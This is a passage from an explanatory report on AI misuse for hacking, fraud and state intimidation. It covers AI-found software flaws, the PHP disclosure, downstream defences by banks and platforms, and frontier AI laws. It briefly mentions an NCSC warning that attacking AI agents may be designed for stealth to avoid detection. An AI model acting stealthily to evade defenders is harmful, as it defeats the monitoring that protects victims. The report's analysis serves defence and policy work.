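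Projects with paid engineers do better. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier collaboration in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, says it has fixed 400 open-source flaws in a project of its own (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that sends maintainers a checked, reproducible demonstration of every flaw. It has reported 120 flaws, and 80% of them now have a fix. He is describing his own project, but the contrast with 12% is large enough to suggest that careful reports help get flaws fixed.

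### More flaws on record, few of them exploited

The public catalogue of software flaws, known as CVE, had gained 93,450 entries in 2026 according to VulnCheck's November count. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* puts the total for all of 2025 at more than 40,000, so the number had roughly doubled before the year ended. Most of the flaws added in 2026 were probably there already, and people found them by searching with better tools.

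Attackers use very few of the flaws that are published. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of the year. That is equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that time, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

The falling ratio of exploited to published flaws is less reassuring than it looks, because exploitation still increased. According to The Next Web, the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% on the previous six months, while the number published rose 45%. Publishing another 10,000 trivial flaws would lower the ratio again without making anyone safer. The ratio also counts every flaw equally, although one flaw in a web server can matter more than a thousand in obscure programs.

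Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. They had exploited two of the 442 catalogue entries that it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck offers this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the rate could be low because defenders found and repaired the flaws first or because most of the flaws were trivial, and the count doesn't show which.

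Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Garrity thinks frontier models are for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. He may well be right about finding flaws, but his view hardly applies to exploiting known ones, which is what attackers mostly do.

The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster is mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, or the catalogue may contain more recently published flaws than before. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, in line with previous years. These figures end in June, before GLM-5.3 became available for download and before Google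 found exploit_agent.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, defenders nearly lost the chance to repair two very serious flaws in the programming language PHP before attackers knew about them. Under some conditions, the flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server language is known.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a 2024 security audit found early signs of one of two flaws in PHP. Work on a repair kept stalling because PHP's small security team couldn't agree on one that wouldn't break other people's software, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. In 2026, researchers scanned PHP with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 11 August someone at the security firm Calif reported both flaws. OpenAI and two other security companies also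 found them. The repair then became the team's top priority and took ten weeks.

The secret got out about two days before the fixes were due. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The PHP Foundation says a software distributor, Chainguard, then released a repaired version early, which let attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day, to 21 October. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes how governments and companies around the world took websites offline.

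OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, in *PHP2Shell*), and the August reports support this. But Amazon later found an attempt to exploit the flaws dating from 17 October (quoted by Tsai, 2026, in *PHP2Shell*), so somebody seems to have known about them before the rumours became public.

The feared mass break-ins had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, and 35 successes against decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. But five days is a short time. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased attack that works reliably on ordinary servers, so a criminal could presumably build one too.

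Cisco Talos estimates that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch, partly because PHP's developers no longer fix older versions.

AI clearly helped the defenders here by showing how serious a neglected problem was. The later problems all arose in work done by people, who had to agree on a repair, keep the flaw secret and install the fix. The 2024 audit received public money, but the flaw was still there two years later. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) concludes that governments should pay for repairs and maintenance as well as audits.

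### The case for defending downstream

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, at the points where harm would reach a victim. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it comes from a salesman or a thief. Email providers, browsers and banks have more context, and many of their defences long predate chatbots.

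The evidence since then has mostly strengthened this argument. Most of the fake dating apps' messages gave Claude no clue to the harm, but Apple and Google could remove the apps. Offenders can download models with weak safeguards or none, but a downstream defence works whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used no AI. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks that the NCSC had seen by November. Security Affairs quoted Anthropic as saying that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos Preview, and that many companies would soon have such models.

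One reply is that organisations have neglected good practice for decades, even though it would have prevented most break-ins. AI makes that neglect more damaging, and a small hospital still has no extra staff to fix it. Martin also reports an NCSC warning that attacking agents may not stay easy to detect if their designers start to prioritise stealth.

Another view is that downstream defences and developers' controls on their models need each other. Limiting access to the strongest models gives defenders time to build downstream defences. Defenders also learn what to prepare for from developers' monitoring. Without that monitoring, the public would know little about Mali's surveillance platform or how the dating apps worked.

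There is a convincing case for putting most of the effort into downstream defence, especially against fraud. The case for dropping safeguards on the few models that can break into well-protected systems is weaker. The case for relying on downstream defence is weakest for state intimidation, where the institution that should protect the victim is often the one making the threat.

### Payments, phone numbers and names

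Even when a fraudster's message is convincing, a bank can prevent the fraud by stopping the payment, and AI can also help with this. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

Delays are among the simplest controls. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. This gives the victim time to talk to someone, and the bank time to ask questions that the fraudster hasn't prepared the victim for. Banks can also freeze stolen money if they act quickly. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze about $848 million in reported fraud, and they froze roughly two-thirds of it. The share for all fraud is much lower, because these victims had reported promptly.

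Liability gives banks a reason to use such powers. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank splits the cost with the receiving bank, which holds the fraudster's account. The trade body UK Finance recorded 20% fewer cases of this kind of fraud in 2024, but the money lost fell by only 2%, and the rule applied for less than three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, the number of cases fell again while losses rose 12%. Fraudsters may have moved to fewer and larger thefts. Reimbursement still helps victims a great deal, but it doesn't recover the money from the thief.

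Identity checks have a narrower effect. Some banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, which catches a redirected invoice but not a romance scam, where the victim knows the account belongs to a stranger. Caller authentication can confirm that a call comes from the number displayed, but it can't detect a cloned voice.

Singapore made organisations register the names that appear on their text messages. Its regulator reported that scams by text fell 64% between late 2021 and mid-2022, as the register came in. Total scam losses still reached about S$1.1 billion in 2024. Closing one channel evidently reduces scams through that channel, but fraudsters use others.

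This is why fraud is harder to judge than hacking on the fourth premise. Banks and phone companies can add checks and delays for everyone at once, which is the closest equivalent to a software patch. But these measures also hold up honest customers, such as people buying a house, and cryptocurrency investment fraud, the largest category of loss in the FBI's figures, mostly bypasses the banks once the victim has bought the coins.

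### Protecting people from threats

The main defence against blackmail with intimate images is fast removal. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish such images, including AI-made fakes, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can also use services that compute a digital fingerprint of an image on their own device, so participating platforms can block copies without their staff having to see the original.

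Removing an image weakens a threat to post it publicly, but does much less against a threat to send it to the victim's mother. In the Australian survey, nearly half of the victims received a threat within a day of first contact, so they are likely to need advice before any image has appeared anywhere. No published figures show whether the removal rules have reduced blackmail.

Platforms can close the fake accounts that states use to harass critics abroad, but replacing an account takes minutes. Platforms may do more good by checking legal demands with the court that supposedly issued them, since the operators of China's "special operations" tried to silence a critic with forged ones.

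Governments that host exiles can also make it a specific offence to intimidate someone on behalf of a foreign state, as Canada did in 2024. Such a law can deter people who put up posters or follow marchers in Vancouver, but it can't protect exiles' relatives in Xinjiang. Encryption and advice on digital security make exiles harder to find, though Mali's platform flags people for using encryption.

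The fourth premise is therefore strongest for intimidation. AI provides a government with analysts, but at best helps its critics hide better. The most important test of these protections is whether any of them leads people to speak more freely, and researchers have not measured this.

### What the laws reach

Fraud, hacking and extortion were crimes long before AI. The newer laws regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, and legislators wrote them with catastrophes in mind.

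| Rule | When it applies | Main duties | Which harms it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Underlying duties since August 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | Cyberattacks, and manipulation on a very large scale |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Catastrophic cyberattack, theft or extortion by AI acting largely alone |
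| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report | Much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Much as in California |

The EU code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The code names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, including offensive cyber ability and harmful manipulation. A mass campaign of deception driven by a model might count as harmful manipulation, but ordinary scams and threats to individuals mostly would not.

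California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the danger is a crime rather than a weapon, the AI must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The list of crimes includes extortion and theft by deception, so fraud and intimidation are formally covered. But the definition excludes the Binance theft, which people directed throughout, and the scam companies' thefts, which total billions but take a few thousand dollars at a time.

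These laws help with everyday misuse mainly by producing information. Today the public relies on what companies choose to publish. Reports of serious incidents would let officials compare developers and notice trends. But Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Illinois's audits could add an independent check on whether developers keep their promises, though not before 2028.

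### Compulsory tests and the power to block

Under all of these American state laws, a developer that has published its framework can still release a model even if others are worried about it. Proposals made in late 2026 would change that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation that would require leading developers to carry out risk assessments and undergo outside testing. It would also place evaluators inside their offices and let the government block dangerous training.

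David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would write rules to suit itself. The criticism has some merit, because compulsory testing costs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars very little and might ruin a small competitor. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would avoid most of this problem.

Safety advocates, by contrast, criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. They called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and objected to a clause overriding some state laws, which Anthropic promised to rewrite. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. That test does not suit AI models well, because evidence that a model is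 dangerous tends to appear either well before anyone misuses it or afterwards.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June took tools away from defenders along with everyone else, which gives some idea of how a blocking power might work. A statute could at least set out what evidence the government needs, who may keep access in the meantime and how a developer can appeal.

Blocking new models would do little to prevent fraud and most intimidation, because the models already on sale are good enough for those purposes. It could do more to prevent cyberattacks, especially in the case of open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. But Chinese companies developed GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no American court could have stopped either release.
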